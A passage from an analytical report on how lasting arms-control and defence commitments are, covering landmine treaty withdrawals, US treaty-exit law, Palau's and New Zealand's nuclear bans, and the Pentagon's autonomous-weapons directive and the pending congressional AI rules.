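The governments argue that mines are defensive weapons and so belong in their defence plans. Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift* quotes Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, as saying that mines suit his country's terrain. Mines slow an attacker, make it harder to clear anti-tank obstacles, and cost little. Russia has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the Ukrainian foreign ministry says this has given the aggressor an advantage over a country bound by the ban.

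The five also followed the rules for leaving. In *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs promises that Finland will keep observing the laws of war and supporting mine clearance abroad. Finland remains bound by other treaty rules that regulate the use of mines without banning them. The army says it will lay mines only in emergency conditions, and will mark, record and monitor them.

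Critics reply that anyone, soldier or child, can set off a mine, and that it may still be in the ground decades after the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and that at least 84 percent were civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) that this danger far outweighs any small military gain. It also objected to the ministers' talk of "new weapons systems", since anti-personnel mines are an old weapon.

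They also argue that the five abandoned a rule for war when they began to think they might have to fight one. All five had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and had condemned Russia's use of mines. While an invasion seemed unlikely, the ban restricted plans that few people expected to carry out.

This criticism is hardest to answer for Latvia and Estonia, whose commanders had recently said they could defend their countries without mines. It is less fair to Finland, which had spent money on replacements and kept the ban for 14 years. Whether mines would help enough to justify the danger depends mostly on how Russia would attack, and the war in Ukraine gives the governments better evidence on that than they had in 2024. But the critics are right about the treaty, because its members had promised to do without mines whatever an enemy did, and Russia's conduct was the main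 reason the five gave for leaving it.

### American mine policy since 2024

The United States never joined the treaty, because it wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea. It followed much of the ban anyway. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, made no new ones, and by Abramson's account used them only once in the following decades, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country.

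These limits rested largely on presidential policy, which has changed repeatedly. President Obama restricted the use of the mines to Korea in 2014, the first Trump administration lifted that restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in June 2022. Biden's policy also ruled out transfers to other countries. But in November 2024, after Trump won the presidential election, the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty that bans them. It announced another shipment in December. Officials called this a limited exception, but the transfers broke a restraint that had lasted 32 years.

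On 2 December 2025, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo rescinding Biden's policy. The memo removes the geographic limit and lets operational commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines. The treaty bans these mines even though they are designed to stop working after a set time. Finland's government needed a parliamentary vote and six months' notice to give its army the same freedom.

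## Laws and constitutions written to be hard to undo

Because American presidents can leave treaties without a vote, Congress has passed laws to slow or prevent some withdrawals.

Lawmakers who fear that a later government will abandon a commitment can raise the number of votes or the length of notice needed to undo it (formal entrenchment). They can also make sure that enough people would lose from undoing it (political entrenchment). President Franklin Roosevelt paid for American old-age pensions with a tax on wages, partly so that workers would feel they had earned the pensions. Congress could abolish them by ordinary legislation, but no party has dared to try.

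Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, two American law professors, compare formal and informal ways of making political decisions hard to undo in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015). Courts and legal scholars worry mostly about the formal methods. For instance, one Congress cannot pass a statute that later Congresses are forbidden to repeal. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians often get the same result by passing policies that strengthen their allies, weaken their opponents or change who can vote. They also doubt that a formal rule can protect anything for long once the powerful groups behind it lose interest.

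### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. Under the Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty, but the Constitution does not specify how the country leaves one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how presidents came to withdraw from treaties on their own. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually took part. When Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory in 1846, the secretary of state wrote that the president had a duty to conform. In 1899 President McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without Congress, and acting without Congress became normal practice during the twentieth century.

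Members of Congress challenged the practice after President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed their case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political matter that courts should leave alone. Justice Powell thought the case was premature because Congress as a body had not formally objected. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide it.

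Congress did not formally object in 2001 either, when George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the missile treaty. Thirty-one members sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the exit.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had little political protection in the United States. Few Americans outside the arms control offices had a job that depended on it, whereas the Pentagon's missile defence agency and its contractors would gain if the treaty ended. Two days after the US withdrawal took effect, work began on the interceptor site at Fort Greely in Alaska.

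### The Open Skies Treaty and the 120 days

In 2019 some members of Congress tried to slow the next treaty exit, from the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed its 34 members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the pictures. A House bill would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on a withdrawal unless the administration met certain conditions. The Justice Department objected, and Congress settled for a milder clause in the defence act of December 2019, which was meant to give it time to react but not a veto. The clause required the secretaries of state and defence to tell four committees, at least 120 days before giving notice to the other treaty members, that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other treaty members.

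President Trump signed the act but declared that he would apply the clause only as far as it was consistent with his powers. His administration informed Congress and gave the other members notice on the same day, 22 May 2020.

The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions had supported the CIA's interrogation methods after 2001, had advised that the 120-day waiting period was unconstitutional. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that the Constitution gives the president the executive power and the sole authority to speak for the country to foreign governments. Giving notice under a treaty's withdrawal clause is diplomacy, the opinion reasons, so Congress may not control whether or when the president does it. The opinion accepts that Congress can legislate on trade, war and a treaty's domestic effects, but concludes that the waiting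 period regulated none of these. Presidents had long maintained that they could leave treaties without asking Congress, but the claim that Congress could not stop them even by statute was apparently new, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The office dated its opinion 22 September 2020, three days after the 120 days would have ended. The treaty required six months' notice, so the United States left on 22 November. If the administration had waited as the law required, the exit would have taken effect on 19 March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president. Biden had criticised the withdrawal and could have cancelled the notice. He might not have, since his administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin and blamed Russian violations. By then the United States had already left, and although the president could withdraw alone, rejoining might have required the approval of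 two-thirds of the Senate. Rademaker (2021), a former State Department official, argued that the proposed ways to rejoin without a new Senate vote were either legally unsound or impractical.

Congress took no formal action after the breach. Few of the treaty's American supporters had much to lose. A Senate committee had predicted in 1993 that the treaty would be "of marginal direct benefit to the United States", which had better pictures from its satellites. Allies without such satellites gained more, but their citizens don't vote in American elections. The closest the treaty had to a local constituency was probably three Republican members of Congress from Nebraska, where the treaty aircraft were based. They had welcomed money for the programme in 2018.

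### Could a court keep the United States in NATO?

NATO has far more American supporters than the Open Skies Treaty had, and Congress has given it stronger legal protection. The defence act that contained the Open Skies clause also barred spending money on leaving NATO, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). In July 2023 the Senate went further and voted 65 to 28 for an amendment to make withdrawal harder, as Marine Corps Times reported in *With eyes on Trump, Senate votes to make NATO withdrawal harder* (2023). Its sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who became Trump's secretary of state in 2025.

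The final law, which President Biden signed that December, forbids the president to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars the use of public money to leave and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before acting. It appears to be the first American statute to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty on his own.

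The option of an act of Congress makes the barrier lower than it looks. A president with enough support in both houses could obtain one through the ordinary legislative process, without two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could hardly have made the requirement stricter, because a later Congress can repeal the whole law by the same process.

A president might also ignore the law, as Trump did with Open Skies, and its sponsors prepared for this. Lawfare describes the proposal as an attempt to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue. Congress has now passed a statute that a president could violate, which Justice Powell had found missing in 1979. The Supreme Court also held in 2012 that judges may decide whether a foreign affairs statute is constitutional when the executive refuses to obey it. That case concerned a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace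 on their passports.

Finding a plaintiff who has suffered the personal harm that American courts require may be harder. Judges usually treat denying members of Congress a vote as an injury to the institution rather than to individual members, so a case would have a better chance if the House or Senate authorised it. An early Senate version of the law set up a procedure for this, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. Either chamber could presumably still vote to sue, unless its majority sided with the president.

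Private parties might also sue over a withdrawal from NATO. Other American laws simplify export licensing and procurement for NATO members and provide visas for NATO staff and their families. A withdrawal would not repeal these laws, but it could leave companies and visa holders unsure of their rights. People who benefit from a treaty can therefore help defend it in court as well as in politics, although none could be certain that a court would hear their case.

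If judges did hear the case, they would probably begin with a test from 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Under that test, a president who acts against a statute wins only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Congress could argue that the Senate's role in making treaties implies some role in ending them. The president could cite the Court's later ruling in the passport case, in 2015, that he alone may recognise foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service does not predict which side would win. By February 2026 no court had ruled on any law of this kind.

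Even a victory for Congress would protect only membership in the alliance. The treaty's mutual defence clause lets each ally decide what action to take after an attack, and a judge is unlikely to order a president to send troops. A president could therefore keep the country in the alliance while telling its enemies that he would not defend it.

### Palau's 75 percent rule

Palau put its nuclear ban in its constitution, where a simple majority could not override it directly. The United States had governed these Pacific islands under a United Nations trusteeship since 1947. The islanders remembered the battles of the Second World War and knew what American nuclear tests had done to the Marshall Islands. Their constitution, which took effect in 1981, bans nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as nuclear power plants and their waste, unless three-quarters of voters in a referendum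 agree.

The United States was offering Palau self-government and a large amount of money under a Compact of Free Association, in return for control of its defence. The compact let the United States send in ships and aircraft without confirming or denying whether they carried nuclear weapons. In 1986 Palau's Supreme Court held that the compact therefore needed the 75 percent vote.

Palauans voted on the compact eight times between 1983 and 1993. It won more than half the vote each time but never three-quarters, according to *Wong v Nakamura*, a ruling by the country's chief justice (Ngiraklsong, 1994). In August 1987 it received 73 percent.

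The *Trust Territory Supplement* from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the ugly campaign before that vote. After the compact failed in June 1987, the government was short of cash and sent more than 900 of its roughly 1,350 employees home without pay. About 500 of them marched on the legislature, and a smaller crowd stayed there until the end of September. The protesters wanted legislators to find money for their wages or authorise a referendum to lower the approval threshold. Legislators who opposed the compact reported threats, and one said he had been injured when his house burned down. The legislature passed the referendum bill in July, and in August 73 percent of voters agreed to suspend the nuclear rule for the compact.

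A group of women challenged the amendment in court. On the night before a hearing in September, a gunman killed the father of a prominent opponent of the compact, and the women withdrew their case. They filed it again in 1988, and the Supreme Court voided the amendment because the legislature had not followed the normal procedure, which required three-quarters of each house to propose it and a vote at a regular general election.

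Under the constitution, as reproduced in Constitute's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*, an amendment to remove a conflict with the compact needs only a majority of votes and approval in three-quarters of the states. Supporters of the compact used this rule in November 1992, when voters adopted such an amendment, this time through a popular initiative. The compact then passed in November 1993 with 68 percent of the vote, less than it had won in 1987, and took effect in October 1994.

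The 75 percent rule blocked the compact for a decade, although the government, the United States and a majority of voters all wanted the compact. This is strong evidence that a voting rule can matter in its own right, though this one also needed independent judges and plaintiffs brave enough to return to court. The drafters left a weakness in the rule, because changing it took fewer votes than satisfying it. An amendment clause that also required 75 percent would have closed this route, but it would have let about a quarter of voters block the compact indefinitely.

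Some opponents had reasons other than defending the nuclear ban. Several legislators told the GAO that they could support a compact with more money and fair payment for land the American military used. The nuclear rule gave them leverage, much as the American licensing law did in the negotiations over nuclear trade with India. Before the last vote, Palau obtained further American commitments on funding and military land use. The amendment suspends the nuclear rule only for the compact, so the rule otherwise remains in force.

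### New Zealand's ordinary statute

New Zealand's nuclear ban has no such voting rule. A simple majority in the country's single-chamber Parliament could repeal the Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act, but the act has lasted since June 1987.

New Zealand's 1987 nuclear-free zone law bans nuclear weapons from the country and nuclear-powered ships from its waters. Prime Minister David Lange's Labour government had already turned away an American warship in 1985 because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. Washington suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand the following year. New Zealand therefore gave up more than states do when they make the shallow promises that Downs and colleagues describe.

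The conservative National Party had opposed the policy but accepted it by 1990, the year it won office. NZHistory's *New Zealand becomes nuclear free* records a 1989 poll in which 52 percent of New Zealanders preferred breaking defence ties to admitting nuclear-armed ships. National's leaders still hoped to relax the law. After the United States said in 1991 that it would take nuclear weapons off most of its ships, Prime Minister Jim Bolger's government announced a review of the ban on nuclear propulsion (Wills and Sinton 1991, *New Zealand*). An expert committee found in 1992 that nuclear-powered ships were safe, but the government left the ban in place.

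The Spinoff's *Labour's long win on defence policy* argues that Labour had made the subject too toxic for National to touch. The same National government was willing to make other unpopular decisions, such as cutting welfare benefits and introducing charges in public hospitals. In 2004 Labour's foreign minister released notes of a meeting at which National's leader, Don Brash, had reportedly told American visitors that the policy would be "gone by lunchtime". During the next election campaign, Brash promised not to change the law without a public mandate, through a referendum or an election pledge, according to the NZ Herald.

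The gains from repeal were also small. Ayson and Phillips point out in *United States and New Zealand* that the American share of New Zealand's trade was higher in 1990 than in 1984, before the dispute. Military relations gradually recovered under the ban, and an American destroyer without nuclear propulsion visited in 2016. Most of the harm to New Zealand had come in the 1980s, and repealing the act would not have undone it. Repeal would have angered many voters, and few of National's own supporters cared about ship visits.

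The act is entrenched differently from Roosevelt's pensions, since almost nobody receives money because of it. It depends on the threat that voters would punish a government for repealing it, which could weaken as the people who remember the 1980s die. The subject is still awkward for governments. NBR's *Nuclear-free New Zealand, corporate lobbying, postnatal care* (2026) included it in a June round-up of a week that the government had spent largely "fighting fires of its own making". In September the foreign minister, Winston Peters, said that the policy had boosted national identity but came with costs (Oliver, *Not without costs*, 2026).

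### How long agencies and programmes last

New Zealand's act might be a lucky exception, so it helps to know how often governments undo the work of earlier ones. The best figures are from the United States and mostly concern domestic policy.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) did much to spread the belief that agencies almost never die. Kaufman took 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them still existed in 1973. This method misses every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), avoided the problem by following agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their beginning. He found that 62 percent had been terminated by 1997.

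Lewis then estimated the risk of termination year by year and found that it rose when political opponents of an agency's creators came to power. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), he found that agencies insulated from presidential control, for example by a board whose members serve fixed terms, lasted longer. Insulation may not fully explain the difference, because Congress probably gives such protection to the agencies it cares about most.

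The 62 percent figure is not the share of commitments that governments abandoned, because an agency can disappear while its work continues elsewhere, as the On-Site Inspection Agency's did. In a count of terminations, the Pentagon's nine-person civilian protection centre would also wrongly count as a success because it has not been terminated.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied programmes instead of agencies in *After Enactment* (2010). They followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that a programme was more likely to be ended the more a later Congress differed in party make-up from the one that had created it. This supports Levinson and Sachs, since elections changed how many supporters the programmes had in Congress but not their legal protection.

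Arms control offices may be more likely to be abolished than these averages suggest, because they provide few direct benefits to voters, such as pensions or roads. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lasted 38 years. A Democratic Congress created it, and after Republicans won both houses in 1994, Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pressed for its abolition. President Clinton agreed in April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many in Washington saw abolishing the agency, which had helped negotiate that treaty, as one of the concessions made to get the treaty approved.

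## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, has less legal protection than any of these agencies and programmes. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, revised it in January 2023, and can revise it again without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days. At the time, Congress was working on a defence bill that could turn much of the existing version into law.

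No treaty requires the directive. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they don't oblige a government to have senior officials approve such a weapon before engineers develop it. The Federation of American Scientists reported when the first version came out that the Pentagon's aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks nobody intended. Coding errors, lost communications and hacking can all cause such attacks, which may hit the weapon's own side.

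### What "human judgment" means

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), an autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen, like a guided missile that steers itself toward a ship the operator has picked. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they choose their own targets while a person watches and can stop them.

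All these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

Judgment is also different from control. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of desert, concludes that the only vehicles there are enemy radar trucks, and releases drones that search it for two hours and attack any radar they detect. Although nobody approves the individual strikes, the commander has decided where, when and why to use force, and that can satisfy the directive.

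Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). "In the loop" usually refers to semi-autonomous weapons, where a person picks each target or group of targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive doesn't require this. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the 2023 revision, was more accurate when he told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

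### Two approvals and a waiver

An autonomous weapon covered by the senior review needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A working group that includes the Pentagon's lawyers, testers and AI office advises these officials.

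Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. A weapon that starts to operate differently, for instance because its software has learned from new data, must be tested again. Operators must be properly trained and have controls they can readily understand.

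The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, such as a warship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision. For other weapons, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Outsiders can't tell how much the review restrains anyone. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, so it is hard to know whether the review has ever stopped one. The directive has remained in place through three changes of party in the White House, which is a long time for a document that the Pentagon's leaders can cancel. But it bans nothing, and like the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, it was probably easy to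 keep.

### The political declaration and the UN talks

In most of the cases so far, a government made an international promise and then built it into its own institutions. With autonomous weapons, the United States started with the domestic rule and then asked other countries to accept something similar. Weeks after the 2023 revision, the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued the final version that November, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The declaration overlaps heavily with the directive, calling for legal reviews, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, testing, and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

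The declaration isn't legally binding and nobody inspects compliance. A US administration could weaken the directive without breaking a treaty, and perhaps without contradicting the declaration, because its wording is so broad. At most, a Pentagon or State Department official who opposed the change could point out that the United States had recently asked dozens of governments to adopt the same practices.

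Governments have discussed stronger rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. By the spring of 2026 it had considered both political declarations and binding rules, but there was still no treaty.

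### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It included an instruction to update the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. The memorandum also called for the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would protect American troops, allies and partners if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

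The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as pending, and no new directive seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, but the committees don't have to publish the notice. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one the public can read. Judging by the president's order, a new version would speed up approval and perhaps testing, but whether it would also change the phrase about human judgment is unknown.

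### What the Senate text would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and a House colleague. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

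The proposal would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, unlike the directive, would list features meant to make that judgment possible. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators reconstruct a mistaken strike. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

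The draft would also ban outright any AI or autonomous system from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports another outright ban, on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, although the Arms Control Association found this ban less specific than other Democrats' proposals.

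The original Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, shows how difficult it is to define "appropriate levels of human judgment." It divides them into Level 1, where a malfunctioning weapon would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2, where the risk would be moderate to high. But these are levels of risk, and the bill doesn't specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either. NOTUS makes much the same complaint about the committee's text.

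The Coons-Reed bill is less strict than the directive in one respect. The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out both reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, so the policy office would have no vote. The Pentagon could keep its stricter procedure, but the law wouldn't require it. Each approval would last three years and cover close variants of the weapon.

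The bill has an exception for weapons that no person continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, notify the congressional defence committees, and wait 30 days to see whether any of them objected. The committees' power to object may not survive a legal challenge. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't veto executive decisions except by passing a new law, so an administration could argue that a committee's objection has no legal force.

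The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for the testing, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress both assigned the new duty and approved the cut, the office could lose the capacity to do its work, as the civilian protection office did.

The House Armed Services Committee's bill addresses a different gap in the directive, which covers weapons but not software that recommends targets to a person. The American military used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would make the Pentagon set guidelines for AI systems that "materially influence" decisions about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called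 this a "big change". But the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself and could presumably change them later.

### The bill in December 2026

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after its leaders arranged to attach an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that a Senate motion to move toward debating the committee's draft failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed and 46 against. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to take up the bill on 27 July.

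In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to use the bill to set such guardrails. There is no public sign that the bill had become law by early December. That delay would be normal, since the previous defence act became law on 18 December 2025. But this Congress ends in early January, and if the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

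### Directive, reporting duty or statute

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report on how it uses and changes the directive, but has not yet put the review itself into law.

| Form of the rule | Who can change it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The defence secretary or deputy secretary | In a day, if they want to; Trump allowed 90 | Officials who apply it, and the defence committees within 30 days |
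| Reporting duty | Congress, though the Pentagon can change the rule it reports on | Usually months, as part of a yearly defence act | The defence committees; the public, if somebody releases the notice |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Usually months, as part of a yearly defence act | Anyone can see a repeal, but a breach may stay secret |

Congress first required notice of changes to the directive. The defence act for 2025 added a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defence secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected length and a description of the weapon. It must be unclassified but can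 have a classified annex.

Section 1061 applies to the directive and "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by reissuing the directive under a new number, but it could do so by abolishing the review. If a new directive let the armed forces field some class of weapon without senior approval, they wouldn't need a waiver that had to be reported. The yearly report would have no senior approvals of those weapons to describe. The committees would receive one notice about the new directive, possibly after it had taken effect.

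The notices could still be useful. An official who has to explain a waiver to Congress in writing may decide that the need isn't so urgent, and a committee that reads several in a row can ask why. But the committees can't stop the weapon unless they persuade both houses to pass legislation. Congress knew about the cuts to the civilian protection office for months and didn't reverse them.

Under a statute, the defence secretary could no longer decide to drop the review, and Pentagon lawyers would have a law to cite when a programme manager wanted to skip a step. Outsiders would find it difficult to enforce, because most of the records would be secret and it is hard to imagine who could show a court the personal injury needed to sue over an untested drone. The Coons-Reed bill also requires legal reviews that follow several existing Pentagon directives "or successor" ones, so the department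 would still write part of the law that binds it, as it does with the Army's interrogation manual.

A supplier can also try to impose limits by contract, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, did. It was one of four companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Pentagon later asked them to allow "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which it thought current models were too unreliable to power. Its terms were stricter than the directive, under which officials could have approved such a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the orders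 in two courts. In the first rulings, a district court in California sided with the company in March, but a federal appeals court refused its request for a stay in April. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any other leading model into an autonomous weapon, so it isn't clear that the refusal prevented anything. Anthropic kept to its terms despite serious consequences, but it could not bind its competitors, and a customer that dislikes one supplier's limits can buy from another. If Bloomberg Law's headline is right, the dispute did help put similar limits into the Senate bill.

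### Would a statute slow the armed forces down?

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be "outdated" six months later, and that the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, is more open to legislation and thinks AI planning tools need at least some oversight from Congress. But he worries that the hard part will be loosening the restrictions in time as the technology improves, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

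Radio jamming illustrates Bender's worry. One reason to build an autonomous weapon is that it can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. A law that required an operator to be able to stop the weapon at any moment would rule it out in those conditions. The Senate committee's requirements for supervision and intervention could have this effect if officials read them strictly. Congress normally passes one defence act a year, so a badly worded requirement might last through several generations of enemy drones, whereas the Pentagon can correct a directive much faster.

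The complaint about fixed definitions is weaker. Although AI has changed greatly since 2012, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon has hardly changed, because it depends on what the operator does rather than how the software works. Tan wants the Pentagon to tighten its definitions but sees no need to replace them. The testing rules are more likely to go out of date, and the Coons-Reed bill contains a dozen of them.

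Supporters of a statute mostly want humans to keep making the decision to kill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of those decisions would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz isn't very worried about the revised directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

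He is probably right that soldiers don't want weapons that might attack their own side. That concern gives the armed forces less reason to worry about a weapon that works reliably against its intended targets but sometimes mistakes a civilian lorry for a target. The senior review matters more for this kind of error, and a secretary in a hurry has more to gain by dropping the review.

The Pentagon is already building an organisation to use these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had deadlines for setting it up. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command, responsible for joint training and doctrine. The careers of the command's officers will depend on autonomous weapons. They are more likely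 to accept the review if it is part of their procedures from the start than if Congress adds it when weapons are already waiting for approval.

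## Chip export controls, AI statutes and AI testing institutes

The Pentagon's directive covers only weapons. For civilian AI, governments have produced a treaty, several rounds of chip export rules, a few statutes and two prominent testing institutes. An agreement to limit AI would probably reuse some of these. None is much more than four years old, and governments have already changed most of them.

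### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" so that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because of the words "or maintain", a government can count existing laws towards this requirement.

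The treaty's duties are firmest for public authorities and the companies that work for them. For other companies, a member may apply the treaty's principles, such as transparency and accountability, or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can change it at any time. The treaty doesn't ban any uses of AI, but members must consider whether some call for a moratorium or a ban.

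The treaty's exclusions matter more for AI restraint. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use. A company could therefore train an extremely powerful model without the treaty applying until shortly before release, and an army's model might never be covered.

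The treaty is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, three or more of them from member states.

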